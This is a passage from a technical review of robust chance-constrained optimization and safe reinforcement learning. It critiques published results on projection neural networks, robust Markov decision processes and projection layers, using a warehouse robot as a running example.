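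Each mean is a sum of positive terms that a geometric program allows, so their total is too. After the change to logarithms, this single constraint is convex, and the shares and auxiliary variables disappear. The first network, or any standard convex solver, could then find the global optimum without restarts.

### What the experiments found

If the box only had to meet the average wall and floor limits, its volume could be 7.1 m³. The robust solutions have a volume of about 3.4 m³ and broke no limits in 100 random scenarios. Valli and colleagues state γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 for the size of the set but give no tolerance for this example. With those values, the volume could not exceed about 3.2 m³ at any tolerance up to 50%, so the published solutions must come from other settings.

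They also solved versions of the problem with up to 30 dimensions. With the mean-covariance set and 20 dimensions, the single network took about 100 seconds. With the mean-support set and dependent limits, the duplex took 744 seconds for 20 dimensions and 1,155 for 30. Standard solvers usually handle convex geometric programs of this size in well under a second, but the published results don't include a comparison with one.

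The main test of robustness compares the robust solutions with solutions that assume a normal distribution. It uses five dimensions, the mean-support set and a tolerance of 20%. The table gives the number of failures among 100 scenarios drawn from each of five distributions.

| | Normal, independent | Robust, independent | Normal, dependent | Robust, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 22 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
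| Normal | 18 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Log-normal | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Logistic | 23 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gamma | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Minimized objective | 0.86 | 2.43 | 0.99 | 4.14 |

The robust solutions fail far less often, but they make the box much smaller. The objective is the reciprocal of the volume, so the rise from 0.86 to 2.43 means the box loses 65% of its volume, and in the dependent case it loses 76%.

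It is also unclear whether the extra protection was needed. At a tolerance of 20%, a solution may fail in 20 of 100 scenarios on average. The solutions that assume normality failed in more than 20 scenarios in only two of ten tests, with 22 and 23 failures. A solution with a true failure rate of 20% would fail in 23 or more scenarios about a quarter of the time, so these counts do not show that either solution breaks the tolerance.

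For the robust solutions, 100 scenarios are enough to show that the failure rate under the tested distributions is well below 20%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 3% if no scenario fails and below about 6.2% if two fail. Checking a tolerance of 0.1% would require a much larger test, because a solution with a failure rate of 1%, ten times the tolerance, would still pass all 100 scenarios 37% of the time.

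Scenarios from these five distributions cannot test the guarantee for the whole ambiguity set, however many are drawn. In the worst case for a single limit, the random total is zero most of the time and just above the limit otherwise. None of the five distributions resembles this. The guarantee comes from the mathematical reformulation. A more informative test would draw scenarios from the worst-case distribution, under which an optimal solution should fail in about 20 of 100 scenarios.

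The results also raise doubts about how close the duplex came to the optimum. The shape problem has two uncertain limits. At a tolerance of 20%, their means can add up to at most 21.1% under the product rule for independent limits and 20% under the sum rule for dependent limits. Shrinking the box slightly makes up the difference, so allowing dependence should raise the objective by at most 8.5% in three dimensions and 7% in five. In the published results, the objective rises by 21% to 141%.

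Different random data for the two cases could explain part of this. The data did vary between experiments, since the robust objectives for five dimensions are 1.03 and 1.82 in one and 2.43 and 4.14 in another. But random differences should favor each case about equally often, and the duplex, which solved only the dependent case, had the worse value in all seven comparisons. Either the duplex stopped well short of the optimum or the two cases differed in some way that the paper does not describe.

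### Comparison with alternate convex search

Valli and colleagues compared the duplex with alternate convex search on the antenna problem, where the objective is the reciprocal of the worst user's signal quality, so lower values are better. For 15 and 20 users, the duplex values in this comparison are identical to those they report elsewhere for *individual* chance constraints, and may have been copied from the wrong column. The middle column below gives the duplex values they report separately for the joint constraint.

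| Users | Duplex, in the comparison | Duplex, joint constraint | Alternate convex search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.03 | 29.07 | 31.14 |
| 10 | 50.23 | 50.23 | 52.04 |
| 15 | 66.03 | 68.76 | 68.66 |
| 20 | 123.48 | 127.43 | 125.34 |
| 30 | 187.55 | not reported | 189.36 |
| 40 | 213.89 | not reported | 210.43 |

In the published results, the duplex does better in every case but the last. With the joint values, it does better for 5, 10 and 30 users and worse for 15, 20 and 40. The differences are small either way. At 40 users, the other method found a better solution, so the duplex had not reached the global optimum when it stopped. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers infinitely many restarts and guarantees little about a finite run.

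The duplex failed in fewer scenarios, at most 2 of 100 against 3 to 5 for alternate convex search. Both counts are far below the 20 the tolerance allows.

### Trained networks for new instances

The largest reported advantage is speed when solving many instances of the same problem. Valli and colleagues train a *conditional recurrent neural network*, which receives the problem data as an extra input and outputs a solution. It solves 100 instances in 5.0 seconds, while alternate convex search takes 501 seconds. For a single instance, both take about 5 seconds.

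These times do not appear to include training, and the paper reports no training time. The trained network saves about 496 seconds over 100 instances, so it is faster overall on those instances only if training takes less than about eight minutes. If training took an hour, the network would have to solve more than 700 instances to make up the time. Alternate convex search can also solve separate instances in parallel. The timing results include neither objective values nor failure counts for the 100 instances, so they do not show whether the fast solutions are good or even safe.

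The convergence theorem holds for each new set of problem data if one reruns the differential equations with that data, but it does not cover these solutions from the trained version. The software behind that version, described on PyPI's *Conditional RNN* page, is an ordinary recurrent network whose starting state is a learned representation of the extra input. Its updates depend on weights learned from examples, not on the gradients of the cost and constraints, so the Lyapunov argument does not guarantee that its output approaches a KKT point.

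In *Reformulating Chance-Constrained Optimization as Neural Network Learning*, Wu, Lisser and Chamoin (2025) train a network to satisfy the differential equations themselves, then retrain it for each new confidence level, starting from the previous solution. They report accurate solutions and less computation than standard solvers need. The solutions are still approximations, and their error depends on how well the network is trained.

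A trained network's answer is easy to check. If it satisfies the reformulated constraints, it is safe for every distribution in the ambiguity set, however the network found it. For the mean-support set with dependent limits, the check only requires adding up the means and comparing the total with ε. In the convex versions, the answer can also serve as the starting point for the original differential equations. They converge from any starting point, so running them restores the guarantee of an optimal solution, and a good starting point should shorten the run.

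## Why the convergence guarantee does not carry over to deep networks

*Dynamical neural network approach for distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process* (Xia, Liu and Chen, 2023) uses a projection neural network to compute a policy. This is the closest existing case to the warehouse robot, but the policy is a small table of probabilities, not a deep network.

### A policy as a point in a convex set

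A *Markov decision process* is a model in which a system moves between states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The example is a machine with five age states. In each state, the operator either repairs the machine or leaves it running. A repair returns an older machine to the youngest state with probability 80%. Without a repair, the machine moves to the next age with probability 90%.

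A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The expected cost is not linear in these probabilities, because repairing more often in state 2 also changes how often the machine reaches state 3. Xia and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its *occupation measure*, the share of discounted time that the system spends in each combination of state and action:

**τ(s, a) = (1 − α) · Σₜ αᵗ · P(state s and action a at time t)**

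The discount factor α is 0.6 here, so the first time step has a weight of 40%, the next 24%, and so on. Expected costs are linear in τ. An occupation measure must be nonnegative and satisfy one balance equation for each state s′:

**Σₐ τ(s′, a) = (1 − α) · q(s′) + α · Σₛ,ₐ p(s′ | s, a) · τ(s, a)**

Here q(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The equation means that all time in s′ comes from starting there or arriving there. It is linear in τ, so the possible occupation measures form a convex set, and the average of any two is also the occupation measure of some policy. Dividing τ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s recovers the policy.

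The operator wants to minimize lost production while keeping the costs of operation and poor-quality output each below 40. Both limits must hold together with probability at least 0.95 for every distribution in a mean-covariance set. The projection network has 37 variables: ten for the occupation measure, two for the limits' shares of the tolerance, and 25 multipliers.

The projection network's solution was to repair the machine in the three oldest states and leave it alone in the other two. A form of alternate convex search found the same policy. Xia and colleagues then drew four groups of 100 normal distributions, in which random shifts raised the mean costs by up to 1, 2, 3 and 3.5 respectively. They report that the projection network's solution met the 95% requirement under all 400 distributions, while the solution from alternate convex search missed it under five, all in the group with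 the largest shifts.

This difference is hard to reconcile with the rest of the published data. The repair probabilities of the two policies differ by less than one in a million, so the policies should pass or fail together. Neither should come close to failing. With the published transition probabilities and mean costs, the average operating cost is about 5.8. The largest shifts could raise it to at most 9.3, which is more than 20 standard deviations below the limit of 40. The five failures must come from other settings or from numerical errors in the occupation measures. The same policy would minimize the average production loss even if there were no limits, so the example hardly tests the chance constraint.

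The model also leaves out the kind of shift that matters most for the robot. Only the costs are uncertain, and the balance equations require exact transition probabilities. Suppose repairs succeeded only 60% of the time. The same policy would then have a different occupation measure:

| State | Action | Share of time if 80% of repairs succeed | Share if 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave running | 30.6% | 27.2% |
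| 2 | Leave running | 26.1% | 24.1% |
| 3 | Repair | 25.1% | 27.7% |
| 4 | Repair | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| 5 | Repair | 9.1% | 10.5% |

A smoother warehouse floor changes the robot's transitions in the same way. Xia and colleagues list ambiguity in both costs and transitions as future work.

Their 95% also refers to draws of the cost coefficients, not to individual runs. Each draw gives one expected total, which already averages over everything that can happen to the machine. A similar constraint for the robot could require the average intrusion to be acceptable in 95% of warehouses, but many individual runs in those warehouses could still break a limit.

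### The gap in the stability proof

The problem is biconvex in the occupation measure and the division of the tolerance. For such problems, Valli and colleagues added random restarts before claiming a global optimum. Xia and colleagues instead claim that a single network converges to a KKT point from any starting point, and adapt the Lyapunov proof for convex problems to show it.

The proof requires a matrix of derivatives to be negative semidefinite, which roughly means that the system does not amplify a disturbance in any direction. One diagonal block of this matrix describes how the policy variables affect themselves, and the other does the same for the tolerance variables. The off-diagonal blocks describe how the two groups affect each other. Biconvexity ensures that both diagonal blocks are negative semidefinite, and the proof concludes from this that the whole matrix is too.

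A function can be convex in each block of variables separately without being jointly convex. For example, xy is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x, so it is biconvex, but along the line y = −x it equals −x², which curves downward. Its matrix of second derivatives has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Biconvexity constrains only the diagonal blocks, and the negative eigenvalue comes from the off-diagonal entries.

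The actual constraint contains such a product, of a safety factor that depends on how the tolerance is divided and a standard deviation that depends on the policy. When the constraint's multiplier is large, this product dominates the matrix and the required property fails. The network may still converge on this problem, as it did in the test, and its resting points are still KKT points, but the proof does not establish convergence from every starting point.

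### From a table to network weights

The robot cannot use a table, because the occupation measure would need an entry for every combination of image and action. Even a camera image of 10 × 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible values. A deep network avoids this by computing the action from the image with a fixed number of weights, but the optimization problem is no longer convex when it is written in terms of those weights instead of the occupation measure.

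Two weights are enough to show the problem. Consider a network with two layers and one weight in each, so that an input x produces the output w₁w₂x. Suppose safety requires an output of at least 1 when the input is 1, and the designer wants the smallest weights that achieve this:

**minimize ½(w₁² + w₂²)  subject to  w₁w₂ ≥ 1**

The solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The point halfway between them is (0, 0), which breaks the limit, so the set of safe weights is not convex. With κ = 1 and m = (λ + 1 − w₁w₂)₊, the projection network is

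**dw₁/dt = −w₁ + m·w₂,  dw₂/dt = −w₂ + m·w₁,  dλ/dt = −λ + m**

If training starts at (1, −1) with λ = 0, the two weights remain exact opposites and both shrink toward zero. Their product is never positive, so the constraint stays violated and λ grows at a rate of at least 1. By time 10, λ has passed 10 and both weights are smaller than 10⁻³⁰ in magnitude. The weights approach the unsafe point (0, 0), while λ, and with it the distance to a solution, grows without bound. In a convex problem, that distance could not increase. The constraint function 1 − w₁w₂ is biconvex, so the example also shows that biconvexity does not ensure convergence from every starting point.

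Only starts on the line w₁ = −w₂ fail, and a random start has zero probability of lying exactly on it. The sum w₁ + w₂ changes at a rate of (m − 1) times itself, so it never changes sign. If λ is not negative, the network ends at (1, 1) when the sum starts positive and at (−1, −1) when it starts negative. A start very close to the line first moves toward the origin, until the growing multiplier pushes the weights away again. Both solutions are also locally stable, with small errors shrinking roughly like e⁻ᵗ, but the network is no longer guaranteed to reach a solution from every start.

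After a small change to the cost, the network is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution. Suppose the designer wants both weights close to 0.2 instead of 0. The network can still settle at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but these now have costs of 0.64 and 1.44. If it starts near (−1, −1), it settles at the worse solution. Both points meet the KKT conditions, but only (1, 1) is optimal.

Larger networks have many more separate solutions, because reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their weights, does not change what the network computes. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million orderings. All of them are equally good, so it does not matter which one training finds, but averaging the weights of two of them generally gives a network that behaves differently from both. Convexity in the weights is therefore not a realistic assumption.

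### What else the differential equations require

To run the equations, a designer needs a formula for each constraint and its gradient. The mean-covariance formula applies only when the margin is linear in the random quantities, but the robot's clearance depends on them through a deep network that acts hundreds of times per run.

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, call exact verification generally intractable when the nominal distribution can have any form. They note that earlier methods for nonlinear robust control can take hundreds of seconds to compute each time step. They use a conservative test instead. If the shift changes each outcome by at most β and the margin falls by at most L per unit of change, a simulated run with a margin above Lβ stays safe under the shift. The probability of a margin of Lβ or less under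 the nominal distribution is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case violation probability, and it can be estimated from sampled runs.

The test was used on models of a racing car and a fighter jet to decide how long a fast policy may stay in control before a cautious backup takes over. The test works for very complicated systems because it only has to accept or reject a few candidates. But a count of runs has no gradient with respect to the weights, so it cannot replace the missing formula in the differential equations.

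Projecting the weights is another difficulty. The networks above project only the multipliers, which would be just as easy with a million weights but lets the weights break the limit until the equations converge. To keep the policy safe throughout training, the designer would have to project the weights themselves onto the safe set. Even with two weights, this projection may not be unique. The problem above is the same as projecting (0, 0) onto the safe set, and it has two solutions. For the robot, even checking whether one setting of the weights is safe requires computing its worst-case violation probability. Some fine-tuning methods for language models project each gradient instead, which changes the direction of an update but does not ensure that the resulting weights are safe.

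Training also replaces exact values with noisy estimates. Suppose the robot violates a limit in 4% of runs and the tolerance is 5%. About 21% of batches of 100 runs will still exceed the tolerance. If the multiplier is zero, each of these batches pushes the weights to reduce violations, even though the policy already meets the tolerance. The other batches do not offset this, because the projection resets the multiplier to zero whenever they would make it negative. With a violation rate of 0.1%, about 90% of the batches contain no violations, and so no example of what to avoid.

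Larger batches reduce the noise but require more simulated runs. In the machine example, the objective had roughly settled by time 300. If a solver took steps of 0.1 and needed 10,000 simulated runs to estimate the robot's violation rate at each step, it would need 30 million runs to reach time 300. A deep network might also take much longer to settle. Learning algorithms can use smaller batches and shrinking steps, but they then need their own convergence proof.

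### Projecting outputs instead of weights

A safety limit can be convex in a network's output without being convex in its weights. In the two-weight example, the output for an input of 1 is y = w₁w₂, and the limit y ≥ 1 is convex in y. Projecting y onto this limit gives the larger of y and 1.

The same idea works for some of the robot's limits. Suppose an obstacle is 1 m ahead and the robot can brake at 2 m/s². A robot moving at speed v needs v²/(2 × 2) meters to stop, so v may be at most 2 m/s. If the network outputs 2.6 m/s, a final layer lowers it to 2 m/s. The speed limit holds for any network weights, so it doesn't require a proof that training converged.

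*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) builds such a layer for convex sets that may depend on the network's input. For linear limits, the layer represents the permitted set as the overlap of a flat surface and a box. Projecting onto either is easy, so the layer alternates between them in a way that converges to the nearest point in both. To train the network, it computes the gradient from the conditions that hold at the final point, without storing the intermediate steps.

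Grontas and colleagues tested their layer on optimization problems with linear constraints and up to 1,000 variables. They counted a solution as correct if no violation exceeded 0.001 and its objective value was within 5% of a standard solver's. The layer solved the vast majority of test problems. DC3, an earlier method that corrects the output in small steps, left unacceptably large violations on the large problems. Grontas and colleagues also used the layer to plan routes for fleets of vehicles, with about 9,000 variables and constraints in a longer case. It enforced limits on position, speed and acceleration, but not collision avoidance, which is not convex. Paths to the left and right of a person may both be safe, but the path halfway between them goes through the person.

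Other layers are faster but less general. *CAffNet* (2026) has a closed formula for any number of linear limits that depend on the input. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) mainly covers convex sets that are the same for every input, such as a motor's fixed limits.

These layers need not restrict what a network can represent. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) shows that a large enough network followed by a projection can approximate any function that respects the limits. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) proves a similar result for networks that output a mean and a covariance. But these results only show that good weights exist. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* notes that it is less well understood whether training converges to the true solution, particularly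 when the layer changes the output a lot. The search for good weights remains nonconvex even though the projection makes the outputs safe.

### Training through a projection

The projection can even make that search harder. If the robot's speed limit is 2 m/s, outputs of 2.6 and 3.5 m/s both become 2 m/s. Suppose the best speed is 1.5 m/s because people are nearby. Lowering the output slightly from 2.6 m/s leaves the robot's speed at 2 m/s, so the gradient is zero and doesn't move the output toward 1.5 m/s.

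Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. They compared two ways of training with a projection. One makes it the last layer of the policy and computes gradients through it. The other treats it as part of the environment, so the policy learns from the results of its corrected actions. They tested both on balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use.

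With an algorithm that trains deterministic policies, several runs failed to converge when the projection was part of the policy, but none did when it was treated as part of the environment. Even then, a perfect estimate of each action's value would be just as flat across aliased actions, because they all lead to the same result. But the learned estimate is imperfect, so it can have a slope that training can follow. For an algorithm that trains stochastic policies and estimates only state values, the two approaches were equivalent.

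Penalizing the distance between the proposed and corrected actions reduced the convergence problems. The penalty favors lowering the robot's output from 3.5 to 2.6 m/s, even though both lead to the same speed. But a penalty on only the current action has no effect once the output reaches 2 m/s. Markgraf and colleagues therefore also trained a separate estimate of future penalties, which can move the policy further inside the safe set. Adding this estimate helped in the balancing and energy tasks, but the simpler penalty was better for navigation. None of these choices affected safety, because the projection corrected every action before the system carried it out.

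### Limits that are not convex

When the permitted outputs do not form a convex set, methods usually approximate the constraints with linear ones near the current output, take a step toward satisfying those, and repeat. *HardNet++* (2026) does this with damped steps, which are shorter and therefore more stable. Its motivation is that penalties during training generally cannot guarantee safe outputs, especially for inputs unlike the training data.

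Most of these methods compute gradients through every correction step, which takes a lot of memory. *Only Project Once* (Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge, 2026) uses one correction step during training and does not compute gradients through it. If the output still breaks a limit after that step, the method increases the penalty on that limit, so the network gradually learns outputs that need little correction. After training, the method allows up to ten correction steps.

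Their three engineering tests show both what is now possible and what the method cannot guarantee:

- **Aircraft design:** All the outputs met the limits. The competing methods that compute gradients through the corrections ran out of memory, in one case only with a batch of eight.
- **City planning for wind comfort:** 98% of outputs met the limits on average, and the same competitors again ran out of memory.
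- **Power grid with 576 constraints:** The largest violation was 0.0015 on average, against 0.0053 for DC3, which took about two and a half times as long to train.

The 98% is a success rate on test inputs. With convex limits, the projection works for every input. Here, the corrections may fail to converge, and how often they fail depends on the inputs, so a distribution shift could lower the success rate.

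An exact solver avoids this problem if it always has a safe fallback. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch*, trained a deep network to manage 1,000 electric taxis in a simulation based on New York trips. The set of permitted actions is not convex, because each taxi must carry a passenger, move elsewhere or charge. Every five minutes, the network proposes a plan, and a mixed-integer program searches for a nearby plan that respects all the limits. If it finds none within three seconds, a simple rule supplies a safe one.

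Total charging power never exceeded the 7,000 kW limit, while a standard learning method without the solver reached about 14,465 kW. The full method also earned $1.22 million, compared with $0.58–0.70 million for the alternatives. It is unclear how much of this came from learning, because the solver maximizes both immediate profit and closeness to the network's plan, and the standard method had neither the solver nor the robust objective.

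The system also uses a Wasserstein ball, which covers demand and travel times. The network trains for high average profit under the worst distribution in that ball. The solver enforces the power limit at each step without using the ball, whatever the demand is.

Planning takes about five seconds per step, which is fast enough for taxis but not for a robot near people. *FAITH* (2026) corrects actions faster by training a second network to imitate the projection. This network is fast even when there are many actions to correct, but learning errors can make its corrections wrong, so it no longer guarantees a safe action.

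### A limit on each input is not a chance constraint

A projection layer guarantees that every output satisfies a limit computed from its input. A chance constraint concerns what happens after the output is applied, including the effects of causes that the network cannot observe.

The layer's guarantee is stronger in one respect, because it holds for every input. It therefore needs no ambiguity set over inputs and does not weaken when unusual images become more common. But it depends on the limit being calculated accurately. Aebersold and colleagues make the same point about all methods that correct outputs, since an inaccurate calculation means the outputs satisfy the wrong limit. At 2 m/s, the robot needs 1 m to stop if it can brake at 2 m/s². If the limit assumes this braking rate but the floor is slippery and the robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 m and hits the obstacle,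 even though the layer worked as designed.

In simple cases, the designer can choose the limit so that it implies a robust chance constraint. Suppose the braking rate stays constant during a run but varies between runs, with a mean of 3 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². A rate of 2 m/s² is five standard deviations below the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, the braking rate falls below 2 m/s² in at most 1/26 of runs (about 3.85%), for every distribution with this mean and standard deviation. If the layer always uses 2 m/s², the robot can run out of stopping distance only in those runs. This bound holds for any network, however nonlinear, because the layer makes safety depend on a single random number, the braking rate.

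The designer can also allow for a shift. If a new floor might lower the mean braking deceleration to 2.8 m/s², setting the layer's assumed value to 1.8 m/s² keeps the same bound. The top speed at a distance of 1 m then falls only from 2 to about 1.9 m/s.

This argument holds only if distance measurements are accurate and a safe command exists at every moment. If someone steps out 30 cm in front of a robot moving at 2 m/s, no command can prevent a collision. Markgraf and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if some policy could keep the system safe from then on. For the robot, this means slowing down before a person is too close.

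Clearance is harder to guarantee this way because it depends on how people move. Under the sum rule, a total tolerance of 5% leaves only 1.15% for clearance after the 3.85% for stopping. A layer that assumed anyone nearby might step into the robot's path at any moment could meet that limit, but the robot would hardly move in a busy aisle.

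## Training a deep policy against the worst case

A layer that corrects each action can slow the robot when a person is close, but it does not teach the robot to choose an emptier aisle. Training can teach this if the score that the policy learns to maximize includes the worst case over the ambiguity set. This method changes only how reinforcement learning estimates future rewards and does not need projection dynamics.

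### The robust Bellman equation

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities for state s and action a lie in a set 𝒫(s, a). The equation for a policy π becomes

**V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P[ R + α·V(s′) ]**

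Here R is the step's reward, α is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. An imagined opponent, often called nature, picks the worst distribution in the set. In a task of fixed length, working backward from the last step gives the policy's worst-case return. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

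Taking the minimum one step at a time is correct only if the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action, an assumption called *rectangularity*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how this assumption makes optimal policies efficient to compute. It also covers a weaker version in which the worst cases for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

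Rectangularity can make the worst case much too pessimistic. Suppose bright light gives the robot a 10% chance of failing at a doorway, dim light gives it a 10% chance of failing in an aisle, and the light stays the same during a run. The true worst case is 10%. A rectangular set allows bright light at the doorway and dim light in the aisle in the same run, which gives 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the set also allows a little probability to shift to failure at every step, these risks add up over the run. A radius chosen for whole runs is therefore usually too large for single steps.

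### The Wasserstein dual

The minimum over 𝒫(s, a) is a search over distributions, which is impractical inside a training loop. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r, duality replaces it with an easier problem:

**min E_P[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E₀[ min over y of ( V(y) + λ‖X − y‖ ) ] − λr }**

E₀ is the average under the nominal distribution, X is a nominal outcome, and y is a changed version of it. The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of change. For each outcome, the inner minimization searches for a change that lowers the value by more than the penalty it adds. The outer problem then has only one variable, λ.

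The formula also applies to whole runs, so the robot's 100 test runs can serve as a check. Let V be 1 for a safe run and 0 for a failed one, with r = 0.8 cm. The best multiplier is λ = 1/22 per centimeter. With this λ, pushing a run into failure lowers the sum if the run is less than 22 cm from the unsafe set, which is true of the four runs at 14, 16, 18 and 20 cm. These four contribute 68/22 to the sum and the other 96 contribute 1 each, which gives (68/22 + 96)/100 − 0.8/22 = 95.5%. The worst-case violation probability is therefore 4.5%, which matches the result from the sorted distances.

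A badly chosen λ only makes the estimate more cautious, because any λ gives a value at or below the true worst case. If the inner search misses the most harmful change, however, the estimate can be too optimistic. Training has to rely on this inner search when V is a deep network.

### The training loop

Nguyen and colleagues used this dual to train their taxi dispatcher against changed scenarios of demand and travel times. Their distance takes the street grid into account, so that a smooth local change in demand costs less than a scattered one. Apart from the solver that corrects the actions, the loop works as follows:

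1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store each step, including the scenario that occurred.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps.
3. For each step, start from the recorded scenario and change it by gradient descent so as to lower the estimated value of the next state plus λ times the distance moved. Keep the scenario within a bounded region.
4. Compute a robust target: the reward, plus the minimum found in step 3, minus λ times the radius.
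5. Train the *critics*, networks that estimate how good each action is, to match this target.
6. Adjust the policy toward actions that the critics rate more highly.
7. Raise λ if the search moved the scenario further than a set budget, and lower it if the search moved it less.

Step 3 makes the training robust, and it requires several extra gradient calculations for every stored step. The gradients also omit the effect of a changed travel time on how long an action takes, so the search is approximate even when it converges.

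The worst case depends on the policy, which makes the policy's gradient harder to define. Suppose the worst-case value of driving at speed v is the smaller of v and 2 − v, because late deliveries are the main danger at low speed and slippery floors at high speed. The slope is +1 below v = 1 and −1 above it, so the value has no single gradient at v = 1, the best speed. Hafsi and colleagues derive a separate slope for each direction of change. When the worst-case model is unique and some stability conditions hold, the robust gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with that model held fixed. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they give a method that never makes the policy worse and approaches points where no direction of change has a positive slope, though such a point need not be the best policy.

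### Why multipliers can fail

The loop so far maximizes reward. The usual way to add a safety constraint is a Lagrangian method, which maximizes the reward plus a multiplier times the constraint value and raises the multiplier while the policy violates the constraint. This method has a sound basis in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning because the problem is convex in the occupation measure. Under mild conditions, *strong duality* then holds, meaning the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same optimal value.

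*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Its counterexample has two states, which we can think of as a machine working or in maintenance. While the machine is working, the operator may request maintenance, and the request succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. After one step of maintenance, the machine returns to work. The operator wants as much working time as possible, but the expected maintenance time must reach a threshold. Both times are discounted by a factor of α = 0.5 per step, so they add up to 2.

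If the success probability were known, working time and maintenance time would always add up to 2. The trade-off would be a straight line, and strong duality would hold. With uncertainty, the two worst cases contradict each other. The worst case for working time is that 75% of requests succeed, and the worst case for maintenance is that only 25% do. With a threshold of 0.1, the formulas give:

| Policy | Worst-case maintenance | Worst-case working time |
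|---|---|---|
| Never request | 0 | 2.000 |
| Request with probability 42% | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| Always request | 0.222 | 1.455 |

The middle policy is the best one that meets the threshold, but no multiplier gives it the highest score. With a multiplier of about 2.45, the two extreme policies both score 2.00 and the middle one scores 1.97. A smaller multiplier gives the highest score to never requesting, which breaks the constraint, and a larger one gives it to always requesting, which wastes 16% of the achievable working time. The middle policy is a low point of the Lagrangian, so simple gradient steps move away from it.

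The dual value is 1.755, so the gap is 0.027, or 1.6% of the best working time. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but they compute it for a threshold of 1. No policy can reach that threshold, since the highest worst-case maintenance is 0.222, and their formula would require a request probability of 8. The theorem still holds because there is a gap at thresholds that policies can meet, although in this example it never exceeds about 0.027.

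The gap closes if the operator chooses at random before each run whether to request maintenance always (45% of runs) or never (55%), which gives averages of 0.1 and 1.755. Ma and colleagues note that an earlier proof of strong duality, from 2024, relies on such randomization. For a robot, this could mean driving carefully in most runs and recklessly in the rest. Ma and colleagues also caution that some methods that use multipliers may still converge despite a duality gap.

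### A method without multipliers

Ma and colleagues instead propose Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), which works on the constraints directly. It adapts an earlier non-robust method called CRPO. At each iteration, it estimates the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of every constraint, then does one of three things:

- If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance δ, it updates the policy to improve that constraint.
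- If the constraints hold but the reward is more than δ below the current target, it updates the policy to increase the reward.
- Otherwise, it records the policy as acceptable and sets the reward target to that policy's reward.

If followed literally, the published pseudocode would get stuck in the third case, because neither the policy nor the test results would change afterward. The convergence proof treats these iterations as reward updates too. With those updates included, the method would handle the machine example well. It would request maintenance more often when the worst case is below the threshold and less often when it is above, and so stay near 42%.

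After T iterations, the guarantee bounds both the loss of reward and the constraint violation by a term of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c. The constant c is the largest total variation distance between two transition distributions in the set for the same state and action. More training shrinks the first term but not the second. An earlier version of the paper omitted the second term, a mistake found in discussion during open peer review.

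The second term, in full 4ℓc/(1 − α)², can be very large. Here ℓ measures how strongly a change in the transitions affects which states are visited. With α = 0.99, as in the experiments, and ℓ = 1, the term is 40,000c. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the guarantee is uninformative once c reaches 0.25%. According to Ma and colleagues, a method by Kitamura and others (2025) avoids this error but needs on the order of 1/e⁴ iterations to reach an error of e, compared with 1/e² for RRPO. The proof for RRPO also assumes that every state is visited often enough in the worst case, and it covers policies stored as tables, not deep networks.

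They tested RRPO on three simulated tasks, using three random seeds and reporting the results as curves:

- **Grid world:** The agent trained on a 4 × 6 grid where every move succeeds, then faced a version where 20% of moves slip. The expected discounted number of times it hit an obstacle or left the grid had to stay below 0.2. RRPO learned a longer, safer route, while CRPO took the shortest one.
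- **Mountain Car:** A car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit for too many steps. When gravity was 20% stronger, RRPO had a much lower cost than CRPO.
- **HalfCheetah:** A simulated two-legged runner must limit its energy use. Robust training without a constraint ran fastest but used too much energy. Among the methods that respected the limit, RRPO beat a robust method with multipliers.

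Another test on HalfCheetah compared RRPO with a robust version of CRPO. CRPO returns a policy chosen at random from its training history, and its rewards varied much more than those of RRPO, which returns the best acceptable policy it has found.

### Expected cost and violation probability

All three tasks limit a worst-case expected cost, as most robust constrained methods do. Such a limit can differ greatly from a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation. The Mountain Car task allows an expected discounted total of four steps above the speed limit, so a policy could speed for four steps in every run and still comply. The grid-world limit of 0.2 is stricter but still permits a violation within the first 20 steps in up to about 24% of runs.

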